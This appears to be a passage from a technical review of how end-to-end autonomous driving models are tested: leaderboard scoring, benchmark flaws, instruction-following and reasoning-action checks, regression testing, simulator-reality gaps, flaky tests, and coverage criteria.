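The usual overall score for these models comes from the CARLA Leaderboard. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the current version, defines the score for one route as:

$$score = R \times P \qquad\qquad P = \frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_j n_j}$$

*R* is the percentage of the route that the car completes, *n<sub>j</sub>* is the number of offences of type *j*, and *c<sub>j</sub>* is the weight of that offence. The final score is the average over all routes. In the older version, which CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* describes, each offence multiplied the score by a fixed factor:

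| Offence | Weight in version 2.1 | Factor in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Driving too slowly also brings a penalty, as does taking more than four minutes to get past a blocked situation. Any part of the route driven off the road earns no credit.

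A car that completes its route but runs a red light and hits another car has a penalty of 1/(1 + 0.40 + 0.70) = 0.476, so it scores 47.6. A car that commits no offence but stops for good after 47.6% of the route gets the same score. A car that completes the route but hits a pedestrian scores 50, higher than both. The score is useful for ranking models in a competition, but a safety argument needs the list of offences behind it.

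CARLA's organisers changed the scoring formula in March 2025 because participants had found that stopping early could raise their scores. Under the old formula, a car that hit other vehicles four times, evenly spaced along the route, scored 100 × 0.6⁴ = 13 if it completed the route but 50 × 0.6² = 18 if it stopped halfway. Under the new formula, it scores 26 for the full route and 21 for half. The organisers advise against comparing scores from the two versions.

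### Bench2Drive and its separate scores

Each of Bench2Drive's 220 short routes has one difficult situation that tests one of five abilities: merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs. With a separate success rate for each ability, developers can see if, for example, a model merges well but rarely gives way, which a single overall score would hide.

The benchmark also has four general scores: success rate, driving score, efficiency and comfort. The success rate is the share of routes that the car completes in time without a traffic violation. According to *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the driving score still applies a separate multiplier for each offence, as in the Leaderboard's older version. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026)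 explains that the driving score also leaves out the penalty for slow driving. Efficiency scores speed separately, by comparing the car with nearby traffic at 20 points along the route.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran eight systems on all 220 routes:

| System | Driving score | Success rate | Time standing still | Original comfort score | Corrected comfort score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | 96.6 | 91.2% | 20.4% | 22.8 | 35.8 |
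| TFv6 | 94.5 | 85.9% | 19.8% | 19.6 | 29.2 |
| SimLingo | 87.7 | 71.2% | 32.2% | 31.7 | 25.9 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 87.2 | 70.0% | 7.1% | 7.8 | 50.3 |
| CaRL | 81.8 | 57.3% | 24.8% | 22.8 | 71.8 |
| Orion | 75.3 | 51.1% | 23.1% | 14.8 | 76.0 |
| VAD | 46.2 | 17.9% | 47.6% | 46.0 | 37.2 |
| UniAD | 37.6 | 11.0% | 45.7% | 39.3 | 72.9 |

PDM-Lite and CaRL receive information from the simulator that a real car would not have. TFv6, the latest version of Transfuser, is the best of the models that drive from sensor data. It has a driving score of 94.5 out of 100 but still failed about one route in seven.

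The benchmark's original comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still (correlation 0.97). The software divided each run into one-second segments and counted a segment as comfortable if acceleration, turning and similar values stayed within limits. Stationary cars always passed, but moving cars almost always failed, partly because the software compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which made the rates look 57 times too large. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues corrected these errors and divided the route by distance instead of time, VAD fell from first place for comfort to fifth.

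They found a more serious problem in Bench2Drive's default controller, which turns a planned path into steering commands. The controller often steered towards the next point on the route instead of following the model's path. In some scenarios it did this in more than half of all frames. Two of the eight models, UniAD and VAD, use this controller. When the researchers stopped the controller from steering towards route points, UniAD's driving score on a subset of ten routes fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's stayed at about 52. A simple program that used no sensor data, drove at 5 metres per second and steered towards the route points scored 48.6.

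Ten routes are a small sample, but a drop of 34 points is hard to dismiss. Much of UniAD's earlier score came from the controller, so the test measured the model and the controller together. Both models also received route points much farther away than those in training. Correcting this raised UniAD's score to 26.1 and VAD's to 59.3. The table's scores for these two models include both corrections.

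### What engineers at a carmaker think of the research

In Liao and colleagues' survey, only 20 of the 100 testers worked on end-to-end models, but carmakers are now strongly interested in testing these models. For *From Research to Practice* (2026), Song, Nouri and colleagues worked with 21 practitioners at an unnamed, long-established car company. Two of the four researchers work at Volvo Cars.

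Four practitioners proposed 12 questions about testing, and five rated them from one to five for importance and urgency. Two questions tied for the highest rating, 4.40: how the choice between a modular and an end-to-end design affects verification and validation, and how to argue that the testing of an end-to-end system is complete. The next highest were whether simulation is credible (4.20) and how to adapt methods such as unit testing to end-to-end models (4.00). The question about completeness was rated only 3.40 when it concerned automated driving in general.

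The researchers searched for papers on the two top questions and selected 17 from 1,389. Sixteen of these generate critical scenarios, meaning especially dangerous or difficult ones, and only one addresses completeness. The 21 practitioners then discussed each method in a workshop:

| Method | What it produces | Practitioners' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| CoCoMagic | Scenarios in which two versions of a system behave differently | Could support regression testing |
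| EpiTESTER | Dangerous scenarios, found by varying the most influential parameters | Highly useful for a growing scenario database |
| AutoFuzz | Varied traffic violations | Promising, but the company cannot yet alter scenarios freely on a large scale |
| CCTest | The hardest conflicts that a car can still manage | Highly valuable, because systems differ most near the safety limit |
| SuS and ApMCMC | Estimates of how often rare failures occur | Similar techniques already in use, but they struggle with many parameters |
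| Driving in Corner Case | Dangerous traffic turned into realistic camera images | Too complex, though the image generation is interesting |
| OSG | Scenarios with a chosen level of risk | Well founded |
| STCLocker | Deadlocks between several automated vehicles | Not a priority at present |
| MORLOT | Violations caused by changing the surroundings during a run | Hard to interpret and possibly unrealistic |
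| MARL-OT | Danger created by several vehicles acting together | Highly relevant |
| MOEQT | Violations of several connected requirements | Doubtful realism and choice of requirements |
| Suicidal Pedestrian | A simulated pedestrian trained to cause collisions | Useful, but not in use |
| CADiffusion | Altered road images that mislead lane detection | Novel and valuable |
| SafeMVDrive | Multi-camera videos of dangerous encounters | Promising, but hard to integrate |
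| Driving into Danger | Clothing patterns that make a model drive unsafely near pedestrians | Highly relevant |
| UniAda | Small pixel changes that disturb steering and acceleration | Doubtful realism |
| SAFR-AV | Variations of real scenarios for broader coverage | Highly relevant, but nobody has defined how much coverage is enough |

The practitioners preferred methods that use real traffic data or otherwise keep scenarios plausible. They took the clothing patterns seriously because they had seen similar failures, in which the system partly or entirely missed a pedestrian whose clothes blended into the background. They also wanted a common framework for comparing the methods.

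These verdicts come from one company, and the practitioners judged summaries of the methods without trying them. The selected papers also don't really answer the first question. Song and colleagues broadened their search because the original terms found few papers, and they then found mostly ways to make a whole system fail. Such methods are useful for an end-to-end model, but they would also work on many modular stacks, and they do not replace the module tests that an end-to-end design removes.

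### Does the car do what the passenger asks?

Vision-language-action models produce driving actions from camera images and text. A passenger can tell such a model to turn left or park in a particular space, so a test also has to check whether the car followed the instruction. Testing a single instruction isn't enough, because a model that always turns left will pass whenever the instruction is "turn left".

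*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests instructions in pairs. Two runs start from the same scene and differ only in the instruction, for example "turn left" in one and "go straight" in the other. Both manoeuvres are safe and possible. A model that always turns left succeeds in half the runs but completes no pair. The criteria for success are strict. For example, to park in space B204, the car must be entirely inside the space, point in a valid direction, and stay there for a set time.

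You et al. tested each model in the CARLA simulator on 64 pairs of opposite instructions, with three wordings of each instruction, so every model drove 384 times. The six main models succeeded in 118 of 2,304 runs. In 110 of those 118 (93.2%), the model failed the opposite instruction. You et al. conclude that models often cannot be relied on to follow instructions even when they drive well.

The 93.2% is weaker evidence than it looks, because models that rarely succeed will rarely complete both parts of a pair. If each model's successes had been spread randomly across its runs, there would have been about five complete pairs, and the models completed four. LMDrive's results are stronger evidence, because it carried out 14 instructions in all three wordings but never the opposite instruction in the same scene, which suggests fixed behavior. Some failures may also come from unfamiliar surroundings,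 since several models learned to drive from real recordings and not in CARLA.

Scenes reconstructed from real roads show more clearly that a model can drive well without following instructions. In 60 runs, Alpamayo 1.5 had no collisions, never left the road, and scored 97.2 out of 100 for progress along the reference path, but it completed none of the 30 pairs. In one scene, it stayed in its lane both when told to stay and when told to change lanes, and it made full progress both times.

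Obeying an instruction can also be wrong. You et al. added six cases in which following the instruction literally would be unsafe or impossible. LMDrive stayed safe in five of them but gave a proper refusal in only two. Some cases required a safe alternative, such as a different manoeuvre, and none of the six models managed this in 24 attempts.

### Does the stated reasoning match the action?

Some of these models also output their reasoning as text, which could partly replace the object list that testers no longer have. For example, the text "stopping for the pedestrian on the right" suggests that the model has detected the pedestrian. This helps only if the text reflects what determines the car's path. Guan and colleagues list the connection between language and action among the open problems of end-to-end driving.

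Driving scores do not test the connection between a model's reasoning and its driving. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models that reason, lists Bench2Drive driving scores of 78.8 for AutoVLA, 77.7 for Orion and 65.5 for MindDriver. Each model would have received the same score with nonsensical reasoning if the car had moved the same way.

A simple check is to compare the model's text with the car's motion. If the text describes giving way, the car should slow down and let the other vehicle pass. A high rate of agreement is reassuring, but the text may describe the path correctly without giving the actual reasons the model produced it.

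Changing the text is a stronger test. The tester keeps the images the same, replaces "pedestrian crossing, stop" with "road clear", and lets the model choose a path. If the path stays the same, the sentence had no influence on it and is poor evidence of why the car stopped. If the car drives on, the reasoning does affect the path, but a single wrong sentence could then cause a crash. This test works only for models that write their reasoning before they choose the path.

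### Retesting a retrained model

Developers retrain driving models often, and each retraining may invalidate some of the earlier evidence. If they replace only the planner in a modular stack, the test results for the pedestrian detector still hold, but they have to test the whole system again. Retraining an end-to-end model can change all of its weights, so a model that learns to drive better in dense traffic may become worse at stopping for pedestrians.

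An overall score can hide failures that a new version introduces. Suppose the old version fails 10 of 1,000 scenarios and the new one fails 8. If none of the failures overlap, the new version fails eight scenarios that the old one passed. Regression testing looks for such losses by comparing versions scenario by scenario. Repeating old scenarios is the obvious way to start, but it can only reveal losses in situations that somebody has already thought of.

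In *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025) used CoCoMagic to search for new failures by comparing the original InterFuser with a version they had retrained on additional data. Each test consists of a source scenario, a changed copy and a metamorphic relation, which states how the driving should change between the two. In one source scenario, the car crosses an empty junction in clear weather. The copy adds rain and a pedestrian on the crossing, so the car should slow down. The original model stopped at a safe distance, but the retrained one kept its speed and passed close to the pedestrian.

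The tool measures how far each version departs from the relation and calculates the difference:

$$Diff = |\max(E_{new},0) - \max(E_{old},0)|$$

*E* is the size of the violation, and a negative value means there was none. In the example, *E* was 1.14 for the retrained model and the original did not violate the relation, so the difference is 1.14. The search develops scenarios and changes in two separate groups, combines them, and keeps those that produce the largest differences. It penalises pairs that are too unlike about 800 situations recorded in earlier simulated drives, which keeps the tests realistic. It also repeats any test with a notable violation twice and takes the median, because the simulator's behaviour varies between runs.

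With 500 tests per search, the average difference was 1.55, compared with 1.11 for random tests and 1.01 for an ordinary genetic algorithm. The ordinary algorithm found more cases only when the researchers accepted mild differences and required the scenarios to be very dissimilar. The tool also summarises its findings as rules, one of which is that the retrained model did moderately better when vehicles on its left drove at similar speeds and obstacles were straight ahead or to the right. Retraining therefore improved the driving in some situations and made it worse in others.

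Some of the relations are questionable. One requires the steering to stay the same when an obstacle in the car's way gets larger, but a car may have to steer further around a wider obstacle. If only the retrained model does so, the tool counts its better steering as a violation. The comparison also misses faults that both versions share. If both hit the pedestrian without slowing down, the difference is zero, so developers still need to test the new version on its own.

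## Can a verdict reached in simulation be trusted?

A failure in simulation is a good reason to investigate a driving system, but a pass should be trusted only if somebody has compared the simulator with reality in similar situations. A simulator can miss a failure the real system would have, which Lambertenghi and colleagues call false confidence, or produce a failure the real system would not have, which they call a false alarm.

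Suppose engineers ran the same 1,000 scenarios in a simulator and on a test track:

| | Fails on the track | Passes on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 35 | 40 |
| Passes in simulation | 15 | 910 |

The verdicts agree in 945 scenarios, or 94.5%, but the simulator misses 15 of the 50 real failures, and 40 of the 75 failures it produces are false alarms. A simulator in which every scenario passes would detect no failures, yet it would agree with the track more often, in 95% of cases. Studies therefore need to publish all four numbers, as Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend.

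False confidence is usually worse than a false alarm, because it leaves the fault in the car, while a false alarm mainly wastes engineers' time. A stricter oracle reduces false confidence but raises more false alarms. For example, if the simulated car has to stop at least a metre before the pedestrian instead of just avoiding contact, fewer real failures stay hidden, but more safe runs are marked as failures.

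### What studies of the reality gap measure

Lambertenghi and colleagues selected their 235 studies from 4,195 publications from 2018 onwards. Of these, 179 try to narrow the reality gap, for example with better sensor models or by surrounding a real car with simulated traffic. The other 56 only measure it.

The studies differ greatly in what they compare the simulation with. In 55 of them, the reference had a real road scene, real sensors and real vehicle control, and 50 of these included experiments with physical vehicles or hardware. Another 49 used a real scene and real sensor data but left out vehicle control, so they allow only offline comparisons, such as between a simulated image and a recorded one.

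| What the study measured | Studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception | 107 |
| Behaviour of the driving system, such as its speed or path | 96 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |
| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration | 37 |

Only 61 studies used at least two of these four families of measures, nine used at least three, and three used all four. Eight reported pass or fail results or how often the driving system disengaged. A study that measures both images and collisions may not test whether one affects the other, and Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine from their data how many studies tested this. Other researchers would struggle to find out because 188 of the 235 studies published no code, data or other material.

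### Why realistic images are not enough

A difference between simulation and reality changes a verdict only if it alters the car's driving enough to turn a pass into a fail, or a fail into a pass. Suppose a simulator produces perfect camera images, but its car brakes at 8 m/s² while the real car brakes at only 7 m/s². A pedestrian stands 13 metres ahead when the car begins to brake from 50 km/h. The simulated car stops after 12.1 metres and passes. The real car needs 13.8 metres, so it hits the pedestrian at about 12 km/h. If the pedestrian stood 30 metres ahead, both cars would pass, and the error in the brake model would not change the verdict.

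More realistic images would not correct this verdict. Crude images do not always lead to a wrong verdict, because the detector may still recognise the pedestrian.

Testers can find which differences between simulation and reality matter by changing one at a time. In this example, they could lower the simulated braking from 8 to 7 m/s² and count how many verdicts change. They should count scenarios near the limit separately, because a large number of easy scenarios would make the braking difference look unimportant.

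### The same road in different simulators

Results differ between simulators as well as between simulation and reality. Sorokin and colleagues found that the lane-keeping system left its lane in only two of three simulators. *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study in which two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, produced inconsistent safety violations for a pedestrian detector.

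Sorokin and colleagues measured how often such disagreements occur, using three lane-keeping systems (DAVE-2, a vision transformer and TCP) and three simulators (BeamNG, Udacity and the one for Donkey Car, a small self-driving model car). They searched for failures in one simulator and reran a selection of the failed tests five times in each of the other two. On average, only 47% of these tests failed in every rerun.

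The other 53% are not necessarily false alarms, because a real car might behave as the simulated car did in the first simulator. Differences in the simulators' physics may not explain all of the disagreement, because each system learned to drive with images from all three simulators and may have learned better in one than in another.

### From a simulator to a small physical car

Researchers can compare simulation with physical driving fairly cheaply by using a model car. One such model is Donkey Car, a 1:16-scale electric car whose simulator serves as its digital twin (a virtual copy of one particular vehicle). According to Biagiola and colleagues, earlier research found that three lane-keeping networks produced statistically indistinguishable distributions of steering angles in the physical car and the twin.

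A simulated car and a physical car can have similar distributions of steering angles and still fail on different roads. The distribution shows how often a car steers at each angle, but not when. A car that steers one second late at every bend can therefore have the same distribution as one that steers on time, and still leave the road. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that failures found in simulation may transfer only partly to the physical vehicle, citing work that includes *Mind the Gap!*, a comparison of a small car with its digital twin.

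Tests with a model car also can't establish how a full-size car behaves. The model has real sensors and motors, but its weight, tyres and speed are very different.

### Combining the verdicts of several simulators

Biagiola and colleagues tried to predict failures by using two general-purpose simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, as "digital siblings". They tested two versions of the driving models DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, one using ordinary simulated images and the other using images altered to look like real photographs. They used a search to generate difficult roads for each simulator, then ran those roads in the other simulator too. They grouped the roads by number of bends and sharpest curvature, calculated each simulator's share of failures in each group, and multiplied the two shares.

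Some roads with three bends failed in Udacity but never in BeamNG, so the product of their failure rates in the two simulators was zero. None of these roads failed in the Donkey Car twin. In another group, with one sharp bend, every road failed in both simulators and half failed in the twin.

The siblings predicted the twin's failures better than either simulator alone in four of the six cases. Averaged over all six, the gain over BeamNG is very small:

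| Simulator | Correlation with the twin's failures | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| BeamNG alone | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Udacity alone | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Both combined | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Using both simulators mainly protects against choosing the worse one, which a tester without a twin or a real car can't identify. When the researchers used the car's largest distance from the middle of the lane instead of failures, BeamNG alone correlated better than the pair with the twin's failures in all six cases.

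The experiment also supports the argument about images. On recorded images, the siblings' steering errors were statistically indistinguishable from the twin's in all six cases, but their failures correlated with the twin's at only 0.42 to 0.71.

Multiplying the shares has a cost, because a real failure that appears in only one simulator disappears from the result. Suppose each of two simulators reveals 80% of real failures and produces a false alarm in 10% of safe scenarios, and their errors are independent:

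| Rule | Real failures hidden | Safe scenarios with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Use one simulator | 20% | 10% |
| Count a failure only if both show it | 36% | 1% |
| Count a failure if either shows it | 4% | 19% |

Requiring agreement between simulators makes sense for engineers who can test only a few scenarios on a track, but it is a poor rule for deciding that a car is safe. The calculation also overstates how well both combined rules work, because real simulators often share errors. If both assume dry tyres with perfect grip, they will produce the same wrong verdict for a wet bend.

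Sorokin and colleagues' method, MultiSim, uses both simulators during the search itself. It looks for roads on which the car strays far from the middle of its lane and the simulators give similar results. Suppose the car strays by 2.4 and 2.2 metres on road A, and by 3.0 and 0.4 metres on road B. A search in the first simulator alone would rank B higher. In MultiSim, A gets credit for the large deviation in the second simulator and for the small difference between the two. With a limit of 2 metres, MultiSim would count only A as a failure.

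On average, 70% of the failures MultiSim found recurred in a third simulator, compared with 65% for digital siblings. The rate for searches with one simulator was 47%, but this is not quite comparable because those failures had to recur five times in each of two other simulators, while MultiSim's had to recur five times in only one. MultiSim has to run every candidate road in two simulators, although a classifier that predicts from the road's shape whether the simulators will disagree can avoid some of these runs.

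Neither study checked its predicted failures on a physical car. Sorokin and colleagues assume that a failure in all three simulators is a real defect, which is plausible but still needs testing.

### When the same test both passes and fails

Repeating a test in the same simulator can also change the verdict. Software engineers call such tests flaky. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran randomly generated tests ten times each in five set-ups. In four of them, they checked whether the car stayed in its lane, kept its distance from vehicles and from fixed objects, and reached its destination. In the fifth, on an empty road, they checked only lane keeping. The table shows the requirement with the most changes of verdict in each set-up:

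| Driving system and simulator | Tests | Tests with changing verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA's built-in driver in CARLA | 1,000 | 16% |
| Pylot in CARLA | 1,000 | 6% |
| Transfuser in CARLA | 100 | 40% |
| BeamNG's driver among other vehicles | 1,000 | 74% |
| BeamNG's driver on an empty single-lane road | 1,000 | 1% |

These changes remained even though Amini and colleagues had fixed the random settings they could control and made the simulators wait for the test program. They conclude that BeamNG is less stable than CARLA, but the comparison also involves different drivers. The last two rows have the same simulator and driver, so the scenario also matters a great deal. Verdicts also depend on the limits chosen. The researchers counted a distance below half a metre as a collision, so a shift of a few centimetres could change a verdict.

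Few of the unstable tests were obvious simulator glitches. Two of the researchers watched recordings of 40 and found one that was physically impossible, in which the streets disappeared and the car was no longer on the ground. In 11 others, a vehicle became unstable, for example by suddenly spinning. The remaining 28 looked like normal driving with small differences. In one example with Pylot, the car avoided a bicycle in one run and hit it in another. Discarding every unstable test would therefore lose evidence of real faults.

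A single run easily misses such faults. With Pylot, 66 of 1,000 tests brought the car too close to another vehicle in at least one of ten runs, but single runs revealed only 19 such tests. On average, then, these tests failed in roughly 30% of runs. If runs are independent, the chance of missing a failure that occurs in 30% of them is:

$$P(\text{missed in } n \text{ runs}) = (1-0.3)^n$$

If a failure occurs in 30% of a scenario's runs, the chance of missing it is 70% with one run, 34% with three, 17% with five and 3% with ten. Getting that chance below 5% takes nine runs, or about 50 minutes per scenario at 5.6 minutes per Pylot run.

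Ten runs are enough to discover the failure but too few to estimate how often it occurs. Three failures in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate from about 7% to 65%.

This also affects how testers should confirm failures. In each validation simulator, Sorokin and colleagues required a failure to recur in all five repeats. A failure that occurs in 90% of runs has only a 59% chance of meeting this rule, and one that occurs in 30% of runs would almost never meet it. Some of the failures that did not carry over between simulators may therefore have been intermittent rather than specific to the first simulator.

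Testers can save time by repeating only the tests whose results are likely to vary. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a single run whether a test's measurements would vary noticeably. At least 89% of the tests their best classifiers selected did vary, and these classifiers found at least 76% of all the tests that varied. For Pylot, this approach cut the number of runs from 10,000 to 3,631, though the cases it found were less extreme than those found by running every test ten times.

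Other measurements vary just as widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of tests were unstable, depending on the definition of failure, and excludes them from its data. *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) reports that 31.3% of benchmark scenarios were potentially unstable in the CARLA simulator and none were in the MetaDrive simulator. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency as causes of instability. With concurrency, several programs run at once, so a camera image may reach the driving system slightly earlier in one run than in the next.

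### Qualifying the simulator

On 7 October 2026, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2026) published ISO/PAS 34506, a scheme for qualifying the virtual test environments used to evaluate automated driving systems. It sets criteria and procedures for assessing these environments in open-loop and closed-loop tests. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes it as the first international standard of this kind. Manufacturers can use it to support the evidence they submit under UN Regulation 185, but it does not replace the regulation's requirements.

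The scheme has three levels: how the simulation environment performs, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. For an emergency-braking simulator, an assessor could ask whether simulated stopping distances match those on a track, whether the makers documented and checked changes to the software, and whether testers use it only for speeds and road surfaces that the track tests covered. Even an accurate simulator can give an unreliable verdict for icy roads if the track tests covered only dry ones.

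ISO/PAS 34506 does not cover validating individual models, such as those for a radar sensor or a car's suspension, so users have to validate these separately. It also does not evaluate the driving system. Qualifying the environment therefore does not show that a car drives well in it, and users have to judge the driving by other criteria.

Users also have to check what a qualified test leaves out. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that Euro NCAP's protocol for virtual tests combines qualification of the simulation with physical checks but allows idealised perception, in which no detections are missed.

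Qualification can also become outdated. A new version of the simulator may represent rain better but braking worse, and a retrained driving system may react to image details that the previous version ignored. Lambertenghi and colleagues propose experiments to find out which comparisons with reality engineers need to repeat after such a change. Until those experiments have results, repeating only a few comparisons saves track time but risks missing a new disagreement between simulation and reality.

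## How do researchers, companies and regulators decide that testing is sufficient?

There is no agreed rule for when testing is sufficient. Researchers usually measure how many kinds of situation their tests cover. Companies combine these measures with requirements and engineering judgement, and regulators increasingly want a written argument that the evidence as a whole shows the car is safe.

### Why testers cannot run every combination

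Suppose a scenario has ten parameters, such as the car's speed, the light and a pedestrian's position, and each can take five values. That gives 5<sup>10</sup>, or 9,765,625, combinations. At two minutes per simulation, running them one after another would take 37 years. Adding an eleventh parameter with five values would increase that to 186 years.

Pairwise coverage, which SMIRK's developers aimed for, keeps the number of test scenarios manageable. It requires every combination of values for any two parameters to appear in at least one scenario. Ten parameters with five values each form 45 pairs with 25 combinations per pair, or 1,125 combinations in total. Each scenario covers 45 of them, so testers need at least 25 scenarios, and in practice a few dozen are enough.

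Full pairwise coverage means that every pair of values has occurred together at least once. It is much weaker evidence about failures that occur only when three values combine, such as a wet road, darkness and a pedestrian in a dark coat. The ten parameters have 15,000 combinations of three values, and a set of 40 scenarios can contain at most 4,800 of them, or 32%.

Full coverage also leaves the values between the chosen ones untested. Autoware's bumper bug caused a crash only if the other vehicle stood within a particular 66-centimetre stretch. A tester who placed that vehicle at five-metre intervals could reach 100% coverage and still miss the bug.

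### Covering the operational design domain

Testers can also divide the operational design domain into cells and count how many they have tested. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) describes how researchers in the PEGASUS project prepared for this by sorting the driving environment into six layers, from road geometry to weather, and then splitting the possible situations into "logical scenarios", each with a range for every parameter.

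For example, a domain with four types of road, three levels of light, four kinds of weather and three traffic densities has 144 cells. If testers have driven in 132 of them, coverage is 92%. The 12 missing cells may all involve heavy rain at night, which could make up 1% of the driving but a much larger share of the risk. A coverage figure is therefore more useful with a list of the missing cells and an estimate of how often each occurs.

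Full coverage would show that the car had driven at least once in every condition on the list, but not that it drove well there or that the list includes everything that matters. In this example, tests could cover all four factors without including temporary lane markings.

A manufacturer can also raise coverage by removing untested cells from the domain. This is reasonable if the car does not drive in those conditions. If heavy rain is excluded, for example, testers have to check that the car detects it and stops safely when it begins during a journey.

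### Traffic scenes as graphs

Fixed lists of parameters are awkward for describing traffic scenes because the number of road users varies. Mühlenstädt and Bause instead represent each scene as a graph. Each road user is a node, and links show whether one follows another, drives in a neighbouring lane or comes from the opposite direction. Their program finds all such relations within set distances, for example 100 metres to a vehicle in front, then leaves out links that other links already imply. If car C follows B and B follows A, the program omits the link between C and A.

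They defined 18 common patterns of two to five road users. One is a cut-out, in which the car in front leaves the lane and exposes another vehicle ahead. The program searched for these patterns in 17,000 real scenes from six US cities and in 2,050 scenes of simulated traffic in CARLA:

| Pattern | Share of real scenes | Share of simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-out at a junction | 8.2% | 0.3% |
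| Oncoming traffic at a junction | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| One vehicle following another, with no others nearby | 31.8% | 42.3% |

All three patterns occur in the simulated traffic, but the cut-out appears in only about six scenes. A tester who required each pattern to occur only once would not notice this gap. Some speeds are also missing within shared patterns, such as vehicles in the next lane at 12 to 15 m/s. These gaps come from the script that Mühlenstädt and Bause used to generate traffic, so they don't show that CARLA can't simulate such scenes.

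A simulated set with all 18 patterns at realistic frequencies would resemble real traffic in how vehicles are arranged. It could still differ in weather, light and how situations develop, because each graph describes a single moment. The patterns also covered only 62% of the nodes across both data sets, which suggests that more than a third of road users did not fit any of them.

Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a neural network to turn each graph into 192 numbers, with similar numbers for similar scenes. Testers can then find gaps that nobody has defined in advance by looking for real scenes that have no close simulated counterpart. This measure has no inherent point of full coverage, because somebody has to decide how similar two scenes must be to count as a match.

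### Starting from the traffic rule

A tester who wants to check one traffic rule needs situations in which that rule applies, and random traffic may rarely produce them. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *STADA*, generate tests from the rule itself. One of their rules requires the car to keep a safe distance while it overtakes a bicycle:

$$(behind \wedge safe \wedge F\,front) \Rightarrow X(safe\;U\;front)$$

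The part before the arrow is the precondition that the car starts behind the bicycle at a safe distance and at some point (*F*) is in front of it. The part after the arrow requires the distance to stay safe from the next moment (*X*) until (*U*) the car is in front.

STADA lists the distinct ways a precondition can come true, called configurations. It then builds a starting scene in CARLA for each one and plans routes that should fulfil the precondition. During the run, it slows down other vehicles ahead of the ego vehicle and speeds up those behind, so that they stay close enough to matter.

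Another rule applies when the ego vehicle begins to follow another car too closely, which means that the two are too close, they are in the same lane, and the ego vehicle is behind. Just before that moment, at least one of these three conditions must be false. This gives 2<sup>3</sup> − 1 = 7 configurations, of which four are physically possible. A tester who tried only one of them might check the ego vehicle catching up with slower traffic but not changing lanes into a small gap.

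Saha and colleagues used eight rules based on Virginia traffic law and a relaxed version of one of them, which together had 15 feasible configurations. They tested two learned driving agents, InterFuser and TransFuser++. With about 80 simulations per agent, STADA reached 12 of the 15 configurations (80%). Random traffic with ten times as many vehicles reached five (33%). Scenes written by a language model reached only one or two, partly because the model produced working code for three of the eight rules.

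One configuration that STADA missed required two cars to arrive at a junction within the same twentieth of a second, which is too strict to be a sensible test. Another required the agent to overtake in the opposing lane, and neither agent did this. Coverage therefore depends on the agent being tested as well as on the tests. If a retrained version starts to overtake in this way, testers will have no earlier results for that manoeuvre.

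Full coverage would show that each distinct way of triggering these rules had occurred at least once, in this case on a single map at noon in clear weather. It would not show that the car obeyed the rules, which requires checking the part of each rule after the arrow. Saha and colleagues report only coverage. As with neuron coverage, a high figure is not enough to justify stopping, though a low one is a good reason to continue testing.

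### How nine companies decide

*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports how nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries described their testing of automated driving. Most of the companies were large vehicle manufacturers.

The practitioners choose what evidence to collect based on the function, its requirements, its operational design domain, the available data and the system's maturity. None described a fixed sequence of tests. Parking and motorway driving, for example, need different scenarios and criteria. Practitioners also consider what each test environment can show. A software simulation may be enough to check a planning decision, but it can't expose a hardware fault or a delay between components. Teams move tests into simulation to save money and avoid danger, and return to real hardware when its behaviour matters.

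Researchers, companies and regulators use measures such as collisions, scenario coverage, success and fault rates, accuracy, human interventions and comfort. One practitioner distinguished between certification scenarios, which set a minimum, and human driving statistics, which set a higher standard for cars already on the road.

Teams decide in several ways when they have tested enough. One practitioner compares results with requirements the team set before the test campaign. Others look at performance and coverage, or wait until additional driving data reveal nothing unexpected. One company releases its system in stages, with a mileage target for each. Two practitioners said they rely partly on experience when the limit is unclear, and two said time and resources also affect how much they test.

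Whether a team sets its rule in advance strongly affects how much a pass means. Suppose a system fails 2% of scenarios and the team requires 100 randomly chosen scenarios without a failure. The system has a 13% chance of passing. If the team keeps drawing new sets of 100 until one has no failures, the chance of passing within five attempts is 51%, even though the system has not improved. A team can avoid this by deciding beforehand how many attempts it will make and counting all the results.

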